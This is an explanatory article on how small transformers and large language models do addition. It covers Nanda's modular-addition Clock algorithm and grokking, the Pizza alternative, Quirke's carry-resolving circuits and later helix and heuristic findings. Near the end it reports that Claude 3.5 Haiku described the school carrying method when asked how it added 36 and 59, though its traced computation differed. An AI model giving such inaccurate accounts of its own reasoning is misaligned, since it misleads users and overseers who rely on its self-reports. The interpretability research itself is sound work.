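# Philip Quirke's studies of addition in transformers compared with Neel Nanda's modular addition and later work on language models

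## What did Nanda's team find in a network trained on modular addition?

Neel Nanda and Philip Quirke are researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by examining its weights and activations. Both studied addition because the right answers are known in advance and a very small network can learn it, so a researcher can check a proposed algorithm against every part of the network. Nanda, who had recently left the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, worked out how a network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Quirke and co-authors later studied ordinary multi-digit addition, starting from a result that Nanda's team had left unexplained.

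### Transformers and how researchers take them apart

The networks are transformers, the type behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, digits or symbols) and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP layers transform the information at each position using simple units called neurons. The network then gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a measure of error that approaches zero as the probability assigned to the right answer approaches 1.

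A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out one computation. Researchers test whether a part belongs to a circuit by interfering with it. Nanda's team relied on ablation, in which researchers overwrite a part's output, for example with zero or with its average, and see what the network then gets wrong. In another method, activation patching, they copy a part's output from one input's run into another's to test whether that output causes the answer.

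### The algorithm

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo P = 113. Each input was two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign, where the network gave its answer. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a full pass through the training pairs. The network fitted those pairs early on, but its test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

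So at some point the network had stopped relying on a lookup table. What it had acquired instead surprised Nanda, who, as Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, stress, did not think of the method until he read it off the weights. The team named it the Fourier multiplication algorithm; later papers call it the Clock. It places the numbers 0 to 112 on a circle and adds them as angles:

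1. The embedding, a learned table that turns each number into a vector, converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency: how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine these by the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
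3. The output weights score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is largest, at 1, when c equals a + b modulo 113.
4. The network does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which becomes 37 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 is 1,400/113 of a turn round the circle, or 44/113 after dropping the whole turns. The number 50 is at 22/113. Adding the two gives 66/113 of a turn, which is the position of 37. Subtracting 113 doesn't change the position because it only removes whole turns.

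One frequency would do if the scores were perfectly clean, but the margin is thin. On the frequency-14 circle the neighbours of 37 are the numbers 8 away from it, 29 and 45, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. Candidate 45 therefore scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network in the paper used five frequencies, and the other four separate the two:

| Frequency k | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 45 |
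|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

(The sums give the five frequencies equal weight. The trained network weights them somewhat unequally.)

The second step is awkward because it needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and a layer of weights can only scale and add. An attention head, however, multiplies the information it moves by how strongly it attends. In this network, each head's attention varied as a wave of a single frequency, and two of the four heads moved information at the same frequency as their attention, which yields the products. The other two heads seem only to amplify the embedding. The neurons supplied further products through their one non-linear operation, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Nanda and Lieberum called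 the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted", and later papers disagree about this step.

### The evidence

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength in the network's embedding, and its later parts made real use of five of them. If the network did not use waves, all 56 should appear at roughly equal strength. The pattern suggests that it does use them, but a pattern in the embedding is only weak evidence of what the rest of the network does with it.

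Nanda and colleagues approximated the output weight matrix, which maps the neurons to the 113 logits, with ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of five frequencies w. The remainder was under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. They then fitted the logits themselves, about 1.4 million numbers over all input pairs and candidate answers, as a weighted sum of five cosines, which explained 95% of the variance with five coefficients.

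The team found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in sines and cosines at one frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variance. Replacing all 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

The cosines miss 5% of the logits, and a formula can fit most of a network's output while leaving out something the network needs. The team used ablation to check for this. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Deleting everything else lowered it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained remainder was doing slight harm. The practical gain was small because accuracy had no room to improve. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output pushed the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing, which shows that the network needs these directions and hardly anything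 else. This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about the inside of a neural network, though the multiplication step relies more on approximate fits than the rest does.

### What happens before the jump

Knowing the algorithm let the team track how it formed during training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while test accuracy still looks flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant are kept in the logits, so it tracks how good the Fourier algorithm has become on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should barely affect a network that has memorised its pairs, but one that relies on the algorithm should do badly.

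By these measures, training has three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises the training data, and training loss and excluded loss fall together. From 1,400 to 9,400, the generalising circuit forms. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, although training and test loss hardly change. From 9,400 to 14,000, in a phase Nanda's team calls cleanup, the memorised material disappears and test loss drops sharply. The sudden drop is thus the last stage of a gradual process, and the generalising circuit is present well before test loss falls.

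The team argues that grokking is driven by weight decay, a pressure that shrinks all weights throughout training. The Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never grokked. Grokking also occurred only within a rather narrow range of training data sizes. With 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised straight away, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

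### Do other networks use the same algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with different random starting weights, primes and amounts of data, and with a second layer. The frequencies and their number changed from run to run, but every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The quality of the fit varied, and for one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosines explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits.

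In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the method extends beyond addition. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another and be undone, such as the rotations of a polygon or the shuffles of five cards. Modular addition is equivalent to combining rotations. Mathematicians can write the elements of any finite group as matrices, so that combining two elements becomes multiplying their matrices. For rotations, the entries of those matrices are the sines and cosines that Nanda's team had found. Chughtai's team proposed that networks learn other groups by multiplying such matrices too, and reported that the networks they trained on seven groups all did so. For the 120 shuffles of five cards, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

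Across 50 runs that differed only in their random start, networks settled on different families and different numbers of them. The researchers found support for weak universality, the idea that networks share a general method, and evidence against strong universality, the idea that they share the actual circuits. Even weak universality is disputed. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Dashiell Stander and co-authors examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit, which sorts the elements into subsets called cosets.

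Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) posed a more direct challenge in *The Clock and the Pizza*, which kept modular addition (P = 59) but changed the network. In one of their two models, they fixed attention to be constant, which removed the heads' ability to multiply. The model still learned to add perfectly and still placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles, a method they named the Pizza. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily.

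The two methods produce different logits. The Clock scores a candidate c by cos(w(a+b−c)). The Pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so the size of its logits also depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. When they are on opposite sides, their midpoint is the centre and the method cannot distinguish between candidates. Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the constant-attention model, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Their standard transformer, which used ordinary attention, behaved like a Clock, in agreement with Nanda's result.

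They then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and saw a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may mix the two, and many did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had properly circular embeddings, and the share was around 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Those figures come from a strict test of circularity and include many networks with artificially weakened attention, so they don't show that two thirds of ordinary transformers avoid circles. Still, they make it hard to claim that there is a single algorithm for modular addition. They also cast some doubt on the weaker fits in the earlier paper. A network in which cosines explain 63.9% of the logits might be a very noisy Clock or might be something else, and in early 2023 Nanda's team had no Pizza formula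 to compare.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the split is less deep than it looks. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. If a sum modulo 91 leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers (a coset), and only one number lies in both sets. A prime such as 113 has no factors to divide by, but a neuron at a given frequency still does something similar. At frequency 14 it responds to numbers that are neighbours on that circle, such as 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53, and its response fades with distance. They call this an approximate coset. Several frequencies give several overlapping sets, and the right answer is the number near the middle of all of them, as the table above shows for 37.

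They found that first-layer neurons fit this description in networks of one to four layers, including both of Zhong's designs, whether the network was a Clock, a Pizza or a plain MLP. Their theory also implies that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a comfortable margin, and the number in trained networks grew at about that rate. This helps to explain why Nanda's networks needed only a handful of the 56 possible frequencies.

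Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two seems to depend on what the description is for. McCracken's version deliberately leaves out how the weights do the arithmetic, and at that level the two are the same. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing which of the two it uses. With only one circle left in place, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

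### Why training finds it

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the most complete explanation so far of why training produces sines and cosines, for two-layer networks without attention. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The paper proves, for a simplified network with small starting weights, that the frequencies within each neuron compete as they grow, and that the winner is the one that starts with the largest magnitude and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights. Nanda and Lieberum had guessed something similar in 2022, from much weaker evidence.

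He and colleagues also show how imprecise neurons together produce a reliable answer. In an idealised network most of the errors cancel, but false peaks half as high as the true one remain at 2a and 2b. For 100 + 50 these would be at 87 and 100, and the network is right because the correct answer, 37, scores higher than both. They also divide grokking into three stages, memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, but these don't correspond exactly to Nanda's. In their runs the weights keep growing and test loss already falls sharply while the frequencies settle, whereas in Nanda's the weights shrank and test loss stayed flat while the circuit formed. This may only reflect the set-up, since the networks, the modulus and the strength of weight decay all differ.

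Researchers can say with some confidence what these small networks compute, but they are less sure why training leads to it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training on this data must produce Fourier features. It objects that a theory that starts by breaking the weights into frequencies assumes part of what it should explain. The paper instead tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data.

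### The five-digit curves

Nanda's team also trained networks on a few other tasks to see whether they would grok. One task was ordinary addition of two five-digit numbers, again with a one-layer transformer, which received each problem digit by digit (1 3 4 5 2 + 5 8 3 2 1 =) and had to produce six digits (0 7 1 7 7 3). The network grokked when it was trained on only 700 examples, but not when it was trained on a constant supply of new random sums, because it then had no fixed set to memorise. In that case, its loss fell in a series of bumps.

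When Nanda and Lieberum split the loss by answer digit, the bumps separated into six curves, each with a sudden drop. A fifteen-digit version had sixteen such curves. Nanda took this as support for a broader conjecture that the smooth learning curves of large models are sums of many small jumps, one for each circuit. The order of the drops varied between runs, although the two leading digits tended to come first, which Nanda called "weird" in a footnote. The last digit ought to be the easiest, because no carry ever reaches it and it needs only addition modulo 10.

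A preliminary look suggested that the five-digit network used some variant of the trigonometric method. Nanda's team did not investigate further, and listed modular addition as the only one of their tasks they had fully interpreted. They had not identified the circuits behind the six curves, and Quirke set out to find those circuits.

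## How do Quirke's networks add and subtract, and how does this differ from Nanda's result?

Quirke's explanation began as a guess about what any network has to learn in order to add. At a 2023 hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety research group, Quirke split column addition into small tasks and argued that Nanda's six curves reflected a network acquiring these tasks digit by digit. Quirke (2023), in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, listed three tasks that each concern a single column:

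- BaseAdd adds the two digits and drops any carry, so 7 + 9 gives 6.
- ForceCarry checks whether the two digits sum to 10 or more.
- Sum9 checks whether they sum to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the right will pass straight through.

Two compound tasks use the results. One adds 1 to a column when the column to its right produces a carry, and the other passes a carry through a column that sums to 9.

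The tasks differ greatly in how much they improve accuracy. BaseAdd alone gets a typical digit right about half the time, when no carry arrives. Handling carries generated in the neighbouring column adds about 45 percentage points. The last 5 points come from cases where the neighbouring digits sum to 9 (one digit pair in ten) and a carry arrives from further right (about half the time). Quirke expected the network to learn the tasks roughly in that order, since the compound tasks are useless until the simple ones work.

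Quirke ran no experiments for the paper, citing inexperience and lack of time. He also seems to have misread one of the observations he set out to explain. Tokens 0 and 1 of the answer, which tended to improve first, were the two leading digits, which depend on the most carries, but he took them to be the units and tens, which depend on the fewest.

### One layer and three heads

Quirke and Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tested the idea on a trained network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023). The paper was published in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on newly generated random sums, and made long carries more common than they would be by chance. Training used about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit problems.

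The network reads a problem such as 54321+77779= one character at a time and then writes the answer from left to right, so it can't use the school method, which starts with the units and carries leftward. It has to write the leading digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry that starts in the units.

Quirke and Barez kept the three column tasks under new names: Base Add, Make Carry 1 and Make Sum 9. In their account, the network works out the thousands digit of a five-digit sum as follows:

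1. The third head does Base Add on the thousands column, with ten possible results.
2. The second head checks whether the hundreds column makes a carry, sums to 9, or does neither.
3. The first head checks whether the tens column makes a carry.
4. The MLP layer combines the three results into the answer digit.

In 17811 + 22222, for instance, the thousands column gives 7 + 2 = 9, and the carry from the hundreds column makes it 10, so the thousands digit is 0. At the next position, all three heads move one column to the right and the network repeats the procedure. The units and tens need fewer steps.

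The attention patterns fit this account, since each head attends to one pair of digits at a time and the pairs move rightward in step. Ablation also supports it. Overwriting the network's memory at any of the first eleven positions, which come before the equals sign, made no real difference. Overwriting the heads' output at one of the next six positions mostly spoiled only the answer digit that the network was about to write. When Quirke and Barez replaced the third head's output with its average, the loss on sums that need only Base Add rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it to just 0.08.

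An appendix gives different figures for what looks like the same test: 4.712 for the important head, and 0.016 and 0.062 for the others. It also numbers the important head differently. These discrepancies hardly affect the conclusion that one head is essential to Base Add, because the gap between that head and the others is so large, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

The evidence for the fourth step is much weaker. The three heads have two, three and ten possible results, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggested that the MLP layer had memorised the right digit for each combination. They showed that the layer was large enough to hold such a table, but said they had not proved that it did.

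As in Nanda's curves, the loss fell separately for each digit. In the middle columns, the network improved at Base Add before it improved at using carries, as the hackathon paper had predicted. It learned the units digit fastest. It also learned the ten-thousands digit faster than the digits between them, which resembles the early learning of leading digits that had puzzled Nanda. Quirke and Barez noticed that the network uses all three heads at the equals sign, more than their algorithm requires. They assumed that the extra computation helps with the leading digits, but did not work out how. They therefore explained why the curves are separate better than why they drop in that order.

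### Where the one-layer network fails

A carry cascade is a carry that passes through several columns because each of them sums to 9. Quirke and Barez predicted from their algorithm that the network would fail on long cascades, and found that it did. The sum 555 + 446 shows why. Its correct answer is 1001, but the pseudocode in their paper gives 0001:

| Column | Sum of the digits | Carry the pseudocode adds | Pseudocode's digit | Correct digit |
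|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For each digit, the pseudocode checks the two columns to the right. It gets the hundreds digit right because the tens sum to 9 and the units produce a carry. For the thousands digit, it checks only the hundreds and tens, which both sum to 9, so it misses the carry from the units.

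Quirke and co-authors later gave the one-layer network's answer to this sum as 0901. A network would produce that answer if it looked back only one column, whereas the pseudocode looks back two. On random five-digit sums, looking back two columns fails whenever two neighbouring columns each sum to 9 and the column to their right makes a carry, which happens in 13,500 of every million sums. Looking back one column would fail on about 174,000. When the researchers trained a new one-layer network to reproduce the original result, it got 12,621 of a million additions wrong. If those test sums were random, the pseudocode describes the network much better, and 0901 may be a simplification or an error on that particular sum.

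### Resolving carries from left to right

Quirke and co-authors then looked for a network that could handle cascades. Adding a second layer worked, while adding attention heads or lengthening the gap between question and answer did not. A two-layer network with three heads, using the same random seed as the failing one-layer network, made no errors in a million sums.

The algorithm that they derived from such networks allows a column to be undecided. For each column, a value called ST records one of three cases: the digits sum to 10 or more (carry), to 8 or less (no carry), or to exactly 9 (uncertain). An operation called TriAdd combines a column with what the network knows about the columns to its right. If the column is certain, its own value stands, and if it is uncertain, it takes the value from the right. The result is SV, the resolved carry. The units column has nothing to its right,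 so a sum of 9 there has to count as no carry. (The researchers' printed formula makes the units value 0 in every case, which would lose real carries and can't be what they meant.)

The sum 555 + 446 now works:

1. The hundreds sum to 9 and the tens sum to 9, so both are uncertain.
2. The units sum to 11, a definite carry.
3. TriAdd passes that carry to the tens and then to the hundreds, so both resolve to carry.
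4. The thousands digit is therefore 1. The hundreds and tens are each 9 + 1, which gives 0, and the units digit is 1. The answer is 1001.

With 444 as the second number, all three columns would sum to 9, no carry would start anywhere, and the answer would be 0999.

The network can work out the columns in any order, as long as the top one is ready when it has to write the first digit. The two-layer, five-digit network that the researchers mapped in most detail starts work while the second number is still arriving, whereas the one-layer network starts at the equals sign. By then, the two-layer network has combined all the columns and can write the leading digit. Quirke and co-authors ran the algorithm as an ordinary computer program on a million sums without an error, which shows that the method is sound but not that the network uses it.

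The network's method is less tidy. It works out whether the tens column produces a carry, then later works this out again from the digits themselves. It uses the earlier, more complete result only when the two disagree. The researchers think the network works this way because, during training, it first learned a rough rule that was right about 90% of the time and added the correction later.

### Subtraction

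Quirke's networks handle borrows much like carries, using the same kind of three-way classification. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, and does not if the upper digit is larger. If the two are equal, it borrows only if the column to its right does.

The sign adds a difficulty because the network has to output plus or minus before any digit. The answer is negative when the top column has to borrow. In 344 − 346, the hundreds and tens are equal, so the sign of the answer, −2, depends on the units. The digits of a negative answer are those of the second number minus the first, so the network also has to determine which number to subtract from which. When the two numbers are identical, no column borrows and the sign should be plus. An early network output −000000 instead, and the researchers corrected this by raising the share of such questions from 0.0001% to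 0.6% of the six-digit training data. One network also predicted the sign early from the first digit, apparently because a number that starts with 8 or 9 is likely to be the larger.

Subtraction was harder for the networks to learn than addition. The researchers trained 46 networks, and 29 made fewer than ten errors per million questions. Those 29 included 13 of the 16 networks that only added and 14 of the 23 that did both, but just two of the seven that only subtracted.

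Some of the networks that both add and subtract started from the weights of a trained addition network. Quirke and co-authors had expected that freezing the copied parts would keep the result easy to interpret, but freezing them constrained learning too much. When the copied parts were allowed to change, they learned new tasks. A head that had done Base Add typically also learned to find the difference of two digits, for both positive and negative answers, and parts that had handled carries adapted to handle borrows. One network used 48 copied parts, 42 of them still for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative one. Networks that learned both operations from scratch shared their parts in a similar way, so the sharing probably happens because the operations are similar rather than because the weights were copied.

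### How strong is the evidence?

The broadest claim is that all 27 accurate networks that can add, 13 addition-only and 14 mixed, contain the same three kinds of parts: those that do Base Add, those that classify columns as carry, no carry or uncertain, and those in the last layer that combine the two results. The heads that do each job and the amount of duplication vary between networks. This resembles the weak universality that Chughtai's team found for groups, a shared method with different circuits. For most of the 27, the evidence comes from an automated search for parts that attend to the expected digits and whose ablation causes the expected kind of error. Such a search can miss other things the network does, even when it finds what the researchers were looking for.

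The researchers used activation patching to test four networks more closely, the addition-only and mixed networks for six and eight digits. Copying a carry from one sum into another changed the answer digit as the algorithm predicts, and control patches that should not have changed the digit did not. These tests support the claim that the networks use a resolved carry, which earlier analyses had left open. They don't show that any single head picks out the column that determines the carry.

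The researchers also tested whether the parts on the map are enough to do the task. In a five-digit addition network with 152 parts (counting each head and MLP layer once per position), they kept the 48 on their map and destroyed the output of the rest. Accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.00 when they kept random sets of parts. The map therefore includes most of what the network needs to add, but some of the other 104 parts account for the missing 6%.

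The same test showed that the map was incomplete for subtraction. The mixed networks still chose the right sign but got particular digits wrong. The missing parts were last-layer heads that deliver the borrow. In the six-digit network, three heads share this job, so ablating any one of them has almost no effect, and the original search missed them. Restoring about ten parts brought subtraction back to at least 0.94, while adding random parts helped little until there were about 80. This is a good repair, but the researchers found the gap only because they had a separate test, and they ran that test on just one network of each kind. It is still unknown where the network first works out the borrow.

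Quirke and co-authors have become more cautious. In the first version of this work, in February 2024, they aimed to "fully verify" an addition network. In the latest, they treat the algorithm as a hypothesis to test against the networks, and they rate their confidence in each method. They rate only the search for the skeleton as high, and the other methods as medium to medium-high. These ratings seem about right, because the skeleton is well supported as a description of which part handles what, but much less is known about the calculations inside each part.

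### The two studies compared

The two teams gave their networks different problems and relied on different evidence.

| | Nanda's modular addition | Quirke's multi-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | One token for each whole number | One token for each digit |
| When a sum is too large | It wraps round at 113 | It carries into the next column |
| Output | One answer, all at once | Several digits, the leading one first |
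| Training data | 30% of 12,769 pairs, repeated thousands of times | New sums at every step |
| Algorithm | Continuous angles on several circles | Discrete tasks, one set for each column |
| Main evidence | Formulas fitted to weights and activations, then ablation | Attention patterns, ablation and patching |

Many of the differences in the algorithms follow from the set-up. If a network receives 100 as a single token, it has no columns to carry between. A network that receives separate digits has to work out the carries before it writes anything, because it writes the answer from left to right. Quirke's network also had no fixed set of training sums, so a memorising stage like the one in Nanda's is much less plausible. Quirke and Barez suggested that their loss curves match Nanda's phases of memorisation, discovery and cleanup, but they based this only on the shape of the curves.

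The accounts also differ in what they predict. Nanda's formula gives a score for every candidate answer. Quirke's algorithm instead predicts which digit will be wrong when a researcher damages a certain part of the network, and which sums a network without the resolved carry will get wrong.

The two algorithms may be compatible, because Base Add is addition modulo 10. A network could place the ten digits on a circle and add them as Nanda's network does, but it would need another way to compute carries. Sums of 2 and 12 land on the same point of the circle, so the angle can't show whether a carry occurred. A simpler possibility is that the network represents the full sum of the two digits, from 0 to 18, and reads both the answer digit and the carry from that.

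Neither Quirke and Barez nor the later work tests which of these happens. Ablating the third head shows that Base Add depends on it, but not how the sum wraps at 10. If the head gives both digits equal attention, it can only add their vectors, like the constant-attention network that Zhong's team studied, and the MLP layer must wrap the sum. The later work lists ten methods of analysis, but none involves looking for waves in the vectors that represent the digits, which was one of the first things Nanda's team checked. The only direct hint from either team is Nanda's preliminary look at the five-digit network, which suggested that the network uses angles.

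## Do large language models add in the way either study describes?

Researchers have found pieces of both algorithms in large language models, but they have not found a large model that runs either algorithm the way the small networks do. Which pieces they find depends a good deal on whether the model represents a number such as 36 as a single token, as Nanda's network does, or as separate digits, as Quirke's do.

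The models in these studies date from 2019 to 2025 and usually had to answer without writing out any working. Their mistakes give clues to how they add but are a poor guide to how well current systems do arithmetic.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues looked for waves in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it on addition. Slow waves, which change little from one number to the next, encoded the rough size of the answer, mostly in the MLP layers. Fast waves encoded exact properties, such as whether the answer is odd or even, mostly in the attention layers. When they trained the same network on addition from scratch, it used only slow waves and was less accurate, so the fast waves seem to come from pre-training on ordinary text.

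*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models, without fine-tuning them, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number and each answer is a single token for these models. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

They propose that these models represent a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers. Including a itself stretches the circle into a helix. When T = 10, for example, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 are directly above one another. These periods suit decimal numbers, whereas the frequencies in Nanda's networks had no such meaning.

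To add 36 and 59, a model could add their angles on each circle. On the period-10 circle, 6/10 and 9/10 of a turn add up to 15/10, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, 36/100 and 59/100 add up to 95/100. This needs no carry, because the period-100 circle represents each number as a whole. Numbers such as 23 and 123 share a position on that circle, but the straight-line part can separate them. Neighbours such as 95 and 96 are very close together on it, and the circles with shorter periods separate them more clearly, much as Nanda's extra frequencies did.

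Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to check whether GPT-J relies on the helix. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, copied in its internal state for the right one, and measured how far the logit of the correct answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer:

| What they copied in | Rise in the correct logit |
|---|---|
| The full state | 8.34 |
| The fitted helix | 7.21 |
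| The circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| A general statistical summary (principal components) | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix thus recovers about 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, and deleting the helix from the state did about as much damage as deleting the whole state. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix when it adds. The helix also works well for subtracting 23, but the general summary does better for multiplying by 1.5. The model's representation of numbers therefore probably has other structure too.

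The evidence for what GPT-J then does with the helix is more mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose three steps:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' total effect. The model can answer 80% of the test prompts correctly with all but about 1% of its neurons held at their average values. When the researchers replaced the inputs to that 1% with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The 75% figure is probably the best single measure of how much of the computation they have explained.

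The main gap is the second step, the calculation of a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the Clock's trigonometric identities for this, but could not isolate the calculation. A helix for a + b shows that the model has computed the sum but not how, since a table of remembered sums could also produce one. The a + b helix also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that its more complicated MLP layers are the reason, and say the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

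Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested the copying step with a more drastic intervention on Llama-3-8B. They stopped the tokens from exchanging information in almost the whole first half of the model, let the last token attend to the others in only two layers, and blocked it from doing so in the layers after that. On sums of three numbers, the model still solved 99.5% of the problems it had solved before, so it doesn't need to work out A + B at an earlier token and then add C. Quirke's two-layer network, by contrast, starts combining columns before it has processed the whole second number. For Llama-3-8B on sums of two numbers, the same figure was only 85.4%, so the restrictions remove something useful for those sums.

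### Rules of thumb and a lookup table

A few months before the helix paper, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion, that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". A small share of the neurons in the middle and later layers each respond to a simple pattern, such as an operand in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. One neuron, for instance, raises the scores of the answer 5 and of results between 4 and 6. The model picks the right answer because that answer's score rises the most in total. Ablating these neurons ruins arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively intact.

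The two descriptions may fit the same neurons. A neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 picks out one position on the period-10 circle, and one that responds to a range of sums could be responding to position on the slow circle or the straight line. McCracken's team made a similar point about Clock and Pizza networks. The disagreement is over whether the neurons together follow one rule. The 75% figure doesn't settle this, because the missing quarter could come from imprecision in the fitted waves or from separate heuristics.

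More recent work suggests that the heuristics don't depend on notation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that the models used for all three formats. When a model failed in one format, copying those neurons' activations from a format where it succeeded corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction errors. However, the neurons come from layers where the answer is already readable, so the transfer may simply copy the answer across.

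The clearest picture of a mixed mechanism comes from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, computes 36 + 59. They built a substitute model in which easier-to-interpret units, called features, stand in for the MLP neurons, and followed which features activate which. Two paths run side by side:

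1. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for the last digits activate a lookup feature for 6 + 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. Both paths feed the output, where 95 is the number that ends in 5 and is close to 92.

The estimate is off by 3, but the answer is still correct because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are much further away. An estimate within 5 of the true sum is always close enough to identify it. The circuit doesn't need a carry because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

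The exact path does the same job as Base Add in Quirke's units column. Together, the exact last digit and the rough size also resemble the fast and slow waves that Zhou's team found. Nanda's network has no equivalent of the approximate path, because a sum's size is not useful modulo 113 once the total has wrapped round.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the lookup feature outside plain sums. For example, it was active when the model predicted the year of a journal citation, where volume 36 and a starting point of 1959 give 1995. When they replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature sets the last digit. This is direct evidence for one path in one example. The tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their published cases are biased toward successes.

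When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. But it had used the same features as before to produce the answer, so its explanation did not match the computation they had observed.

### How far ahead does a model look?

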